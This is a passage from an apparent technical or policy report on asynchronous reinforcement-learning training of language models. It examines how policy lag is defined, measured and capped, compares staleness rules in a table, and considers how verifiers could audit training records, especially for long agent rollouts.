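The lag in a run can exceed the cap in its settings file. Li and colleagues set a threshold of eight for the asynchronous runs in their single-turn experiments, but they explain that it limited the amount of outstanding work and did not strictly limit each answer's lag. Suppose a system allows eight batches' worth of answers to be in progress or waiting. Most answers will reach the learner within eight updates, but a very slow one could still be in progress after twelve, while faster ones overtake it.

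ASP's lag also depends on timing. Chikhi and colleagues estimate it as

$$d\approx Q+\frac{T_{\text{save}}+T_{\text{convert}}+T_{\text{load}}+T_{\text{gen}}}{T_{\text{train}}}$$

where $Q$ is the number of batches already waiting. The times on top are those for saving the weights, converting them for the actors, loading them and generating a set of answers, and $T_{\text{train}}$ is the time per update. In one of their runs, the queue was almost empty and the lag came to about 3.3. If the times on top added up to 330 seconds and an update took 100, for instance, the lag would be 3.3. Faster learner hardware that cut the update to 60 seconds would raise it to 5.5 without any change in the settings.

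The unit of lag matters too, as it did for OpenAI Five, because a limit of "at most 8" would permit very different training runs depending on how lag is defined. Meituan's system sends out new weights after each training step, and a step in its tests contained 16 updates, so a lag of three versions could mean 48 updates. Motif's cap of one refers to a single update. In *Stale but Stable*, a lag of eight describes how often the actors receive weights, while in Li and colleagues' tests of different caps it is the maximum age of the data the learner will accept.

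A regulator might prefer to limit how far the policies have drifted apart, because that is what affects learning. One measure is the *effective sample size*,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ are the importance ratios of $N$ samples. It equals 1 if all the ratios are the same and falls as a few of them dominate. With ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 5, it is 64/112, or about 0.57. Piché and colleagues found that in-flight updates gave a higher maximum lag than any of their conventional runs, yet an effective sample size similar to that of the run with eight updates per round. The old tokens made up only part of each answer, so the maximum lag exaggerated how old the data was.

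This measure suits a developer better than a verifier, because it depends on probabilities that the actors report, and a developer could report false ones to make drift look smaller. Version numbers are cruder, but a verifier can match them to hashed weights. The transcript should therefore record the actual lag, for each token if versions can mix, along with the cap on lag and the definition of a version.

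### Comparing the rules

| Rule | What becomes easier to check | Reported cost | Gaps in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full synchrony | All answers in a round come from one version | Roughly half the speed on 128 GPUs, more in some production runs | No timed comparison with only one update per round on a large cluster |
| One version per rollout, in a bounded window | One checkpoint per answer, with no switching points | None against one mixed-version system; slower learning with a wider window | No comparison with systems that keep the old cache |
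| Finish the current set before loading weights | One checkpoint for all answers to a question | Empty places while the longest answer finishes | Learning tested for only 30 updates, on mazes |
| Cap of one update, older rollouts discarded | Few old versions needed at a time | Lost rollouts and waiting, with no figures published | No comparison with a looser cap |
| Version on every token, with a minimum fresh share | Which tokens counted in the update, and their lag | Some text generated but not used | Thresholds and their effects unpublished |
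| No cap, but realised lag recorded | The lag after the fact | No waiting, but slower early learning and a risk of collapse | Depends heavily on the update rule |

On this evidence, the most promising requirement for answers of ordinary length is that each rollout be generated by a single version of the model. This removes several of the verifier's problems, and the only direct comparison showed no loss of speed. Full synchrony would simplify the record further, but it would slow training enough that many developers would resist it.

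The evidence is weakest for the largest models. Meituan compared its 500-billion-parameter production system only with synchronous training, because running every alternative at that scale would have cost too much. Upstage and Motif trained large models successfully with caps on lag, but neither reports results without a cap. The controlled experiments on lag used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer.

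Long agent tasks are harder because the rules begin to conflict. Meituan reports that its system generated rollouts up to 6.2 times as fast as synchronous training on agent tasks, which suggests that synchronous training would be especially slow there. Li and colleagues' multi-turn tests allowed the model at most eight turns, while Motif's terminal tasks allowed 100 turns and an hour. In the run Reflection AI describes, some rollouts took more than six hours.

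Suppose the learner finishes an update every ten minutes and the cap is three versions. A six-hour rollout written by one version would be 36 versions old at the end, so the learner would have to wait five and a half hours or discard it. If the actor loaded new weights along the way, at most the last 40 minutes of the rollout, about a ninth, would be within the cap. A rule that required a substantial share to be within the cap would still exclude the rollout. A low cap would therefore push developers away from long tasks or encourage them to slow the learner down. For these runs, a rule could instead allow a high lag and require the developer to keep every version that contributed, which is practical because the weight changes can be stored compactly.
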